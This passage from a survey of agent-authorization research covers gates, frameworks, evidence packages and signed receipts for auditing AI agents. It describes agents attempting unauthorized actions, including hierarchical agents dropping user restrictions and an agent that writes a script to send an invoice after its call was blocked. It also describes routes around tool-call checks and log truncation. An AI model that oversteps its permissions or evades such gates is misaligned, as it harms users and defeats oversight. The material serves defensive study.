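- hostile text leads an agent to use permissions beyond its task
- an attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more authority than it needs

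They derived eight requirements from these. Every permission must trace back to a person, and an agent that delegates work may pass on no more authority than it has. Tokens must work only for their holder and expire quickly, keys must rotate, and withdrawals of permission must take effect promptly. The system must log every privileged action, and software outside the model must make the authorization decisions.

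| System | Method | Threats that defaults don't prevent | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a scripted agent | All four | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Read the tool-execution code | All four | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Read the tool-execution code | All four | None |
| MCP authorization, July 2026 | Read the specification | Three, with partial protection against stolen tokens | One fully, five partly |

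The first three rows look the same but are based on different evidence. Running LangGraph with a scripted agent shows that a forbidden call reaches the tool in the version tested, but not how often a live model would make such a call.

Reading code is a reasonable way to show that a check is missing, since no number of runs can prove that, but the reader has to find every place where the check could be. Dantuluri and Sundi inspected the base classes that run tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, so they could have missed a check elsewhere. They also didn't confirm that a forbidden call takes effect in either framework.

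A specification shows what a compliant implementation must do but not how any product behaves, and it can be read in different ways. For example, the paper gives MCP partial credit for key rotation and withdrawal of access in one table but rates both as outside the specification's scope in another.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a "default runtime" to represent common practice, and it failed against all four threats. They designed it without any of the eight protections, so the failure adds no evidence about real frameworks. The two audits overlap only on LangGraph. For CrewAI and AutoGen, the finding comes from a vendor's single reading of the code.

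Neither audit changed a tool after approval, but a framework that doesn't check argument values will probably also send a new `copy_to` address.

### When the evidence is in another system

An adapter can work correctly and still leave the gate without the information it needs. Ferrando tested this with an agent that handles security incidents. The agent gets approval for a report through a local LangGraph tool, then sends the report through an MCP tool. Each report must have an earlier approval for the same incident. A second monitor checks the report's destination and content.

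Ferrando wrote seven sequences of actions containing eight attempts to send a report. The gate should refuse six of the attempts and allow two. He ran all seven sequences in three configurations, for 21 executions and 24 decisions.

| What the approval monitor received | Forbidden reports sent, of 6 | Permitted reports blocked, of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph and MCP events, labelled by incident | 0 | 0 |
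| The same events without incident labels | 1 | 0 |
| MCP events only, labelled by incident | 0 | 2 |

With MCP events alone, the monitor never received an approval, so it blocked both legitimate reports. Without the labels, it allowed a report on one incident based on an approval for another. The test is small and uses scripted actions in a simulated environment, but each failure follows directly from what the configuration left out.

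Ferrando states the general condition formally. Let τ and τ′ be two possible histories of a session, obs(τ) what the gate receives from a history, and b(τ) the correct answer. A gate can be right in every case only if

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′)

A gate can decide every case correctly only if histories that look the same to it require the same answer. Otherwise it will get at least one of them wrong, whatever its rules. A tester can check the comparison grid for two scenarios that produce identical action records but have different correct results. The fix is to give the gate the missing information, if the framework makes it available.

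Adapters can also change the meaning of a rule by leaving out events that seem irrelevant. Suppose a rule requires an approval within the last six events. If one adapter doesn't report routine diagnostic steps, an old approval will appear more recent in that framework, and the gate will allow a call that it would refuse elsewhere.

### Actions that bypass the adapter

Because coverage differs between frameworks, a comparison should disclose how much control the gate had in each. Wang's system records how it is attached to each runtime, meaning the software that runs the agent:

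| Attachment | Control over actions |
|---|---|
| Code inside the runtime, or hooks around each action | Strong |
| Session adapter or API gateway | Moderate |
| Bridge to a hosted platform | Selective |
| Observer that receives records afterwards | Weak |

Each action's record also shows whether the approval step could have blocked it. Without this, the same "approved" label might describe both an action that waited for a reviewer and one that had already happened.

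Wang ran 24 scenarios in each of four kinds of runtime, producing 96 traces. The system had to choose whether to allow an action, simulate it first, ask for approval or block it. It chose the expected response every time, compared with 58.3% of cases for fixed rules and 37.5% for a simple risk score. Wang keeps the scenarios and thresholds secret, so outsiders can't check whether they favour the system.

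The evidence about what happened was much less complete. For each action, let E be the stages at which the runtime should have produced a record, such as before and after a tool call, and O the stages at which it did. Completeness is then

|E ∩ O| ÷ |E|

The result was 0.516, so about half of the expected records were present. Wang attributes this to deliberately including runtimes that offer little access. One of the four kinds of runtime reports actions only after they happen, so a decision to block has no effect there. Blocking was the correct response in 24 of the 96 traces. If each scenario has the same correct response in every runtime, six of those 24 decisions came too late to stop the action.

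Some actions never appear as tool calls. A coding agent may write a script and run it later, and the script may do something that a rule forbids. A tool-call hook receives the command that starts the script but not the actions the script takes. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves enforcement into the operating system's kernel, where it covers processes, files and network connections, including those that the agent's scripts create.

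The evaluation used 38 rules from real coding projects, such as running the tests before saving a change to the repository. For each rule, a coding agent wrote two sessions that complied and three that broke it. One violation used a direct tool call, another used a script, and the third was hidden in a file that looked harmless to run. Agents then continued from these recorded sessions under each system.

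| System | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant sessions wrongly disrupted, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| A model judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| Data tracking between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane with explanations | 86 | 18 |

The three systems that check tool calls did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations, but they caught almost none of the hidden ones. ActPlane still had a high error rate, disrupting almost a quarter of compliant sessions.

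In the middle column, a violation counts as corrected only if the agent complied afterwards, so the column doesn't measure prevention. ActPlane detected about three-quarters of the violations whether or not it gave explanations, but when it refused an action without giving a reason, agents usually failed to correct their behaviour. Missing explanations could also affect comparisons between frameworks, since one framework may pass the gate's explanation to the model while another returns only an error.

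In a separate test, ActPlane prevented 78 of 106 unsafe outcomes. Some of those it missed were uploads or database changes inside another service, and it would miss the invoice supplier's copies for the same reason. That test used the OpenHands framework, while the 190 sessions used Codex. ActPlane therefore worked under both frameworks, but the tasks were different, so the results don't show how the frameworks compare.

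A grid of tests can expose these gaps by producing each forbidden effect with a direct call, from a script and through another agent. If the gate stops only the direct call, the tester should report the other two routes as uncovered instead of averaging the three results.

### Does the framework change what agents attempt?

Only tests with live models can show whether a framework leads agents to attempt more forbidden actions.

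Cao and colleagues ran all 13 of their models with basic tool calling, where the model is simply given the task and its tools. They also tested four of the models in two more elaborate frameworks. In ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning before each action. The planner-executor, which uses LangChain, makes a plan and then carries it out. The study covers 25,207 runs, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this total includes the ReAct and planner-executor runs.

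The table compares basic tool calling with the planner-executor. The final column is the share of all runs that completed the task without overstepping. The planner figures in that column are calculated from the other published rates.

| Model | Runs that overstepped | Completion among runs that didn't overstep | Completed without overstepping, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 61% → 8% | 94% → 23% | 37% → 21% |
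| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 43% → 26% | 93% → 42% | 53% → 31% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 39% → 7% | 70% → 19% | 43% → 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% → 21% | 39% → 24% | 34% → 19% |

The planner appears to make three of the four models much safer, but an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to overstep. With the planner, the models completed far fewer tasks, even in runs where they stayed within their permissions. As a result, the share of runs that were both complete and within permissions fell by at least two-fifths for every model.

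The agents' failures under the planner could come from planning in general or from a weakness in this setup. The experiment doesn't show which, so the results don't justify a conclusion about LangChain. Comparing only completed runs would help separate caution from failure, although the tasks that agents complete under a planner may be the easier ones.

How the agents are arranged also matters. *MasDrift* gave the same 600 tasks and tools to single agents, groups of equal agents, and hierarchies in which supervisors divide the work. In each task, the user reserves some actions for later approval. For example, an agent may have to draft a medical referral letter but wait for approval before faxing it, even though it has access to the fax tool.

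| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Equal agents | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Hierarchy | 11.7% | 97.1% |

Averaged across five models, the rate of unauthorized actions rose from 2.7% in hierarchies with one level of supervisors to 19.8% in those with three, but barely changed when the number of equal agents increased from two to eight. Deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls, so depth may not be the only cause of the increase.

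A likely reason for the difference is that the user's restriction can get lost when a supervisor restates the task for another agent. More than 70% of these losses occurred at the first handoff. The effect also depends on which model receives the weakened instructions. When GPT-5.6 Sol supervised workers running the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, hierarchies took unauthorized actions in 24.9% of tasks. The rate was 1.0% when every agent was Sol and 9.4% when every agent was Nano. The published percentages for the all-Sol teams are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that these teams attempted 200 tasks instead of 600, but the smaller sample would not explain so large a gap.

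These rates can't be compared with those of Cao and colleagues. In *MasDrift*, the user states which actions are reserved, whereas Cao and colleagues also include limits that a professional would be expected to know. This may be why single agents overstepped much less often in *MasDrift*. Both studies show that a gate can face very different numbers of forbidden attempts from the same model, depending on the software around the model. The unauthorized execution rate removes part of this difference by dividing by attempts, but it doesn't adjust for differences in the kinds of action attempted.

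*MasDrift* also compared two gates across its multi-agent arrangements. One checked every call against a policy derived from the user's original request. The other passed the policy from agent to agent, and each agent could narrow but not widen it. The second gate prevented every unauthorized action, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required and cut completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. The first gate let some unauthorized actions through but blocked at most 3.5% of required calls.

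In the main runs, the researchers automatically approved every call that the first gate held for the user, which affects the gate's figures. A real user might have prevented some of the unauthorized actions, and the 3.5% leaves out permitted calls that the user would have had to approve. Even so, the comparison is a reason for an adapter to take the permission in the action record from the original request rather than from what the last agent passed on.

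None of these studies ran one gate in several frameworks against the same set of tool changes. Wang's 96 traces come closest to the comparison grid, but they don't include tool changes. A small experiment could fill this gap. Three frameworks, five kinds of change with a matched control for each, and four arms ranging from no gate to the full gate would make 120 combinations. A scripted caller could run each combination a few times. Running each one three times with each of five live models would take 1,800 runs.

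## How can an outsider verify the results?

An outsider can check a published result in four ways, each more rigorous but also more work than the one before: recompute the figures from the raw records, replay the recorded requests through the gate, rerun the agents, or have another team write new scenarios.

| Check | What it can expose | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the figures | Arithmetic and scoring errors, dropped attempts, repeated runs counted as independent | The records are genuine and complete |
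| Replay the requests | Decisions that the published gate and policy don't produce | The records match what the agents sent, and the host obeyed the gate |
| Rerun the agents | Blocks that the host ignored, routes around the gate, results that depend on one model | The scenarios are representative, and the outcome check finds the harm |
| Write new scenarios | Weaknesses that the original scenarios never tested | The new team has correctly judged what the agent may do |

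Suppose a vendor runs 15 scenarios 20 times each and claims that its gate allowed no unauthorized executions in the 300 attempts. In the vendor's test, the invoice supplier adds the `copy_to` field and the agent tries to send invoices to an outside address.

The raw records contain 312 attempts, because 12 timed out and the vendor replaced them with new runs. The test mailbox shows that three of those 12 invoices arrived before the timeout, so the rate is 3 in 312, or about 1%. Even if 0 in 300 had been correct, the 95% Wilson interval would extend to 1.3% if the attempts are independent, and to 20% if each scenario counts only once. Recomputing the results from the raw records can also reveal scoring faults like those in Gupta's archive.

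The outsider then replays the requests using the published policy. The gate allows 20 requests that the records mark as blocked, because the vendor had corrected the policy before the test but published the old version. Replaying the matched controls shows how often the gate blocks ordinary lookups, which the vendor's claim leaves out. But if an adapter had removed `copy_to` before recording a call, the replay would repeat that error.

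Next, the outsider reruns the test with a newer model. In 6 of 300 attempts, the gate blocks the agent's call, but the agent writes a script that contacts the supplier directly, and the invoice goes out. The vendor's older model had never tried this. A smaller difference could be due to chance. If the true rate of unauthorized executions is 0.5%, a test of 300 independent attempts has a 22% chance of finding none, so finding one or two in a rerun wouldn't show that the original records were false.

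Another team then writes scenarios for a different kind of change, in which the agent loses access to billing while a lookup waits in a queue. The gate releases all 40 of these lookups because it never checks access again. New scenarios can also contain mistakes, so when their results disagree with those of the originals, as some of the rebuilt ROGUE-AI incidents did, the outsider should examine both sets.

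### What the vendor has to publish

Each of these checks depends on material that a vendor can easily leave out.

| Material | What an outsider can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The policy in force during the test | Tell a bad rule from a faulty gate |
| Scenarios and their matched controls | Find out whether the gate also blocks ordinary work |
| Tool definitions before and after the change, with the server's code | Confirm that the change created the hazard |
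| Versions of the gate, adapter, framework and model | Tell a different result from different software |
| Every request and the gate's raw decision | Recompute the rates or replay the requests |
| Final states, such as mailboxes and database rows | Confirm that a blocked action had no effect |
| Excluded attempts, with reasons | Put them back into the denominator |
| Scoring code | Find errors in how the vendor classified outcomes |

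The server's code matters most for a silent behaviour change, where the two tool definitions are identical.

### Three evidence packages

*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a package that supports both recomputing and replay. It comes from the same project as *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, whose test scenarios are secret. In ZeroGate, an approval service signs a short-lived pass for one exact action. Just before the action runs, a local gate checks that the request still matches the pass, then marks the pass as used.

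The evidence includes 4,800 file uploads to Microsoft's Azure storage and a separate set of scripted decisions. Test programs produced all the requests, so a reader doesn't need a language model to repeat the tests. The archive contains the code, frozen records and databases, and a reader without an Azure account can check several things:

- The manifest lists the size and hash of every file, so it can reveal an accidental change.
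- The signatures show whether the expected approval service signed each pass.
- Replaying the scripted decisions shows whether the archived code still produces them.
- The gate's database should agree with the exported records.
- The files downloaded from Azure after the test should match the approved content.

Someone who replaced both the files and the manifest could make them agree, so readers should get the manifest's expected hash from another source. None of these checks can show that the recorded times weren't falsified. Readers also need the archive with the corrected evidence, which the project's public 0.1 release doesn't contain.

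In the scripted tests, the gate allowed none of the 1,360 requests that it should have refused. The upper limit of the confidence interval for its error rate is 0.28% if the requests are independent. But they came from only 68 templates, adapted to four kinds of task and repeated five times. Counting each template once raises the limit to 5.3%. Wang acknowledges that the cases are related and doesn't present the interval as a security guarantee.

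Readers can also replay the same requests with parts of the policy missing. The policy wrongly allowed 140 requests without the comparison between the pass and the action, and 240 without the checks for outdated policies and data. The test can therefore detect some broken gates.

Outsiders can do little to verify the results in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* because Zhu and Wang (2026) don't distribute the code or the task-level data. The paper describes a gate that requires the agent to state what a tool call will do, then compares the statement with facts held by the server. The package has thorough internal checks, in which a verifier hashes the code, results and tables, and rejects altered files or totals that don't match. An outsider could build a new gate from the rules printed in the paper, but that would test the design rather than the published results.

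Their own recheck shows how much a team can learn from saved outputs. In July 2026 they recorded 224 attempts by four models to write these statements. They later ran the saved statements through a newer version of the checker without calling any model. The number of decisions that matched the expected answer fell only from 156 to 152, so someone comparing only the totals would have missed most of the changes. Individually, 56 decisions became stricter, including 47 that changed from review to denial.

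Because the saved statements were the same both times, these differences can't come from the models. But the team did not keep the models' raw responses or a full record of the original settings, so it can't reconstruct the exact prompts and code from July.

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing et al., 2026) tests agents with third-party skills, some of which contain hidden harmful steps, on 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones. Each run's manifest records the benchmark snapshot, model, framework adapter version, date and a hash of the configuration. The release also includes complete records of what the agent did and the evidence behind each judgment, so a reader can judge the runs again without the original agent model. Cases that depend on meaning need a person or another model as judge. Readers who have access to the models can also rerun the agents with a published command.

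Judging the runs again could change one of the main comparisons. With Claude Haiku, attacks succeeded in 27 of the 91 malicious tasks (30%) when the model had only a basic set of tools, and in 72 (79%) when it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. However, 56 of the basic runs were inconclusive, compared with one in Claude Code. Without the inconclusive runs, the success rates are 77% with basic tools and 80% in Claude Code. The omitted runs may differ from the others, so these figures don't show that running inside Claude Code has no effect. With the trajectories, a reader could investigate.

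The judging prompt in the paper lists three outcomes for malicious tasks, but the results use five. To repeat the analysis, a reader also needs the rule that divides "did not follow instruction" into the remaining categories.

None of these three papers reports that an independent team has rerun its package. Wang mentions outside exercises in the project's earlier work but says they aren't evidence that anyone has replicated the current package.

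### How a signed receipt works

Evidence packages cover a finished test. A receipt, which is a signed record of an authorization decision or an action, lets an auditor check one decision made during ordinary use. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, built a receipt system for two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It works as follows:

1. Before a tool call runs, an adapter translates it into a common action record.
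2. The gate evaluates the action against the current policy.
3. The gate hashes the policy and the action, then writes both hashes and its decision to a log. Each log entry also includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain.
4. The gate returns its decision only after saving this entry to disk. If the write fails, it blocks the call.
5. Later, the system copies the decision, tool, time, hashes and other details from the log entry into a receipt and signs it.
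6. An auditor receives the receipt, the full action and the log up to that entry. The auditor must get the signer's public key from a trusted source, because an impostor could supply a matching key with a false receipt.
7. The auditor's software verifies the signature, the hashes and the chain, then compares every copied field with the log entry.

The final comparison is easy to leave out, and one published version of CATP omitted it for five fields: the decision, tool, time, reason and matching rule. Zhou made 13 test cases, mostly receipts that contradicted their supporting evidence, and signed the receipts with a valid test key. The faulty version gave the correct answer in only eight of them. For example, it accepted a receipt whose decision differed from the one in the log. After Zhou added the missing comparisons, the software handled all 13 cases correctly with the same inputs.

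The test shows that verifying a signature isn't enough. It doesn't show that an outsider could forge a receipt, because the person making these receipts had the signing key. The package includes the signed receipts and both sets of results, so a reader can repeat this test without a language model.

Zhou also tested the gate in the real coding agents, with a program choosing the tool calls in place of a model. As intended, the agents carried out all four allowed actions and none of the four denied ones. On one computer, the gate added a median of about 85 milliseconds per call, and verifying a receipt took 174 milliseconds.

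### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose the policy approves `invoice_lookup` by name and ignores its arguments. The gate then allows a call that includes an outsider's address in `copy_to`, and the system signs a receipt that accurately records the wrong decision.

In CATP's own tests, a rule against writing to a folder named `secrets` blocked the write in Claude Code but not in Codex, because Codex's edit command doesn't put the file path in a separate field. A valid receipt for the Codex write would show only that the gate allowed it.

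Information can also disappear before the gate computes a hash. The Codex adapter joins a command's arguments with spaces, so it gives the two arguments `a` and `b` the same record as the single argument `a b`. The two commands produce different output but have identical hashes, so someone checking the receipt later couldn't tell them apart. Zhou found this with artificial inputs and didn't show that an attacker could exploit it.

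A call's effect may also differ from the signed decision. If the invoice supplier's new code sends a copy elsewhere, the receipt will still correctly show that the gate allowed a lookup of invoice 4471. The host can also run a call that the gate recorded as denied. Zhou found that a logging program could cause this in Codex by holding back the gate's answer until the gate had finished, so that Codex missed the denial. A tester who adds logging to collect evidence should therefore check again that blocking works.

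A valid receipt also cannot show that the log is complete. If a queue releases an invoice lookup without sending it through the gate, the log has no entry for it. Someone can also delete the newest entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes every check. An auditor can detect some of these deletions by keeping a checkpoint, which is a fingerprint of the log at an earlier time. Zhou tested this on a log of 600 entries with a checkpoint at entry 400, and detected a cut to 350 entries but not a cut to 550. CATP can prepare checkpoints, but the operator has to arrange for someone outside to keep them.

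### Receipts from the service that receives the call

CATP's receipts come from the machine that runs the agent, so anyone who controls the machine and its signing key can create false ones. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol, Sello, in which the receiving service signs the receipt instead. The change matters most when an agent's owner doesn't control the computers that run it, as when a retailer hires a contractor to operate its support agent.

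The agent presents the billing service with a signed access token that contains the retailer's encryption key. The service verifies the token, then creates a receipt that records the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the retailer can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public log that independent witnesses also sign. The retailer uses the token's hash to find the receipt.

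| | CATP | Sello |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | The machine running the gate | The service receiving the call |
| What the signer observes | The proposed call and the gate's decision | The call that arrived and the service's response |
| Call blocked by the gate | Recorded | Not recorded, because it never reaches the service |
| Call that bypasses the gate | Not recorded | Recorded, if the service issues receipts |
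| Who could lie in a receipt | Whoever controls the machine and its key | The service |

The two kinds of receipt are most useful together. If the contractor's log shows that the gate blocked a lookup at 10:31, but the billing service's receipt shows that the service returned the invoice, the block had no effect. A service receipt with no matching gate decision suggests that the call bypassed the gate. An outsider could match the records only if the two systems shared a call identifier or hashed requests the same way.

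Sello offers less protection against a rug pull, because the supplier that changed the tool also signs the receipt. A dishonest supplier can record the invoice lookup but omit that it also sent a copy elsewhere. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest, but that doesn't help if only the dishonest service has access to the invoice.

The public log makes it hard to alter or remove a receipt after publication, but the log can't contain a receipt that the service never published. Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. The paper specifies the protocol and measures the speed of its cryptographic operations, but this doesn't show that the protocol catches misconduct in use.

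### Replaying the model and proving the decision

Receipts don't show whether the declared model actually produced a call. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), which is not by the author of CATP, proposes a way to check this. A certificate names the agent's model and contains a hash of its tool manifest, which lists each tool's version, permissions and code hash. If the manifest changes, the agent loses access until someone approves the new version. A verifier can later give the named model the recorded inputs and compare its answers with the recorded ones. If they differ by more than a declared threshold, the verifier reports a possible substitution.

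Passing these replays limits how often a substitute could have behaved differently. If a share ε of the agent's interactions would fail the comparison, the probability of passing n independent, randomly chosen checks is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Requiring this probability to be at least α gives the paper's bound:

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With 300 passed checks and α = 0.05, ε is at most about 1%. This limit covers differences from the declared model, not unauthorized actions. If the genuine model had proposed sending an invoice to a stranger, a replay that reproduced the proposal would still pass.

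Models also don't always give the same answer twice. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that the reproducibility of their answers varied 5.8-fold. A verifier has to tolerate larger differences from a less reproducible model, which makes it harder to detect that another model has been substituted for it. If the provider withdraws the model, outsiders may be unable to replay its answers.

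The certificate would detect new code in an open-source tool but not in the invoice supplier's tool, because when a tool's source code is unavailable, the manifest hashes only its published name, version and interface.

Zhou built the system and ran it with live models in chains of 5 to 20 agents. It detected all seven kinds of attack in those runs and raised no false alarms. Unit tests covered nine more attacks, and an analysis of existing records covered another three. The evidence for those 12 is weaker because the live runs didn't include them.

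A zero-knowledge proof lets an outsider confirm that a calculation produced a stated result without seeing private inputs, such as a vendor's policy. A vendor that wants to keep its policy secret could in principle use one to prove that the policy required the gate to block a certain call. The auditor would also need evidence that this policy was in force, such as a hash of it recorded before the call.

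CATP includes an optional version that uses Groth16, an established proof system. Generating a proof took a median of about half a second, including setup, and checking one took less than a millisecond. But this version covers a narrower authorization rule than CATP's ordinary policies, and its current setup keys are for development only. Like a receipt, the proof doesn't cover what happens after the decision.
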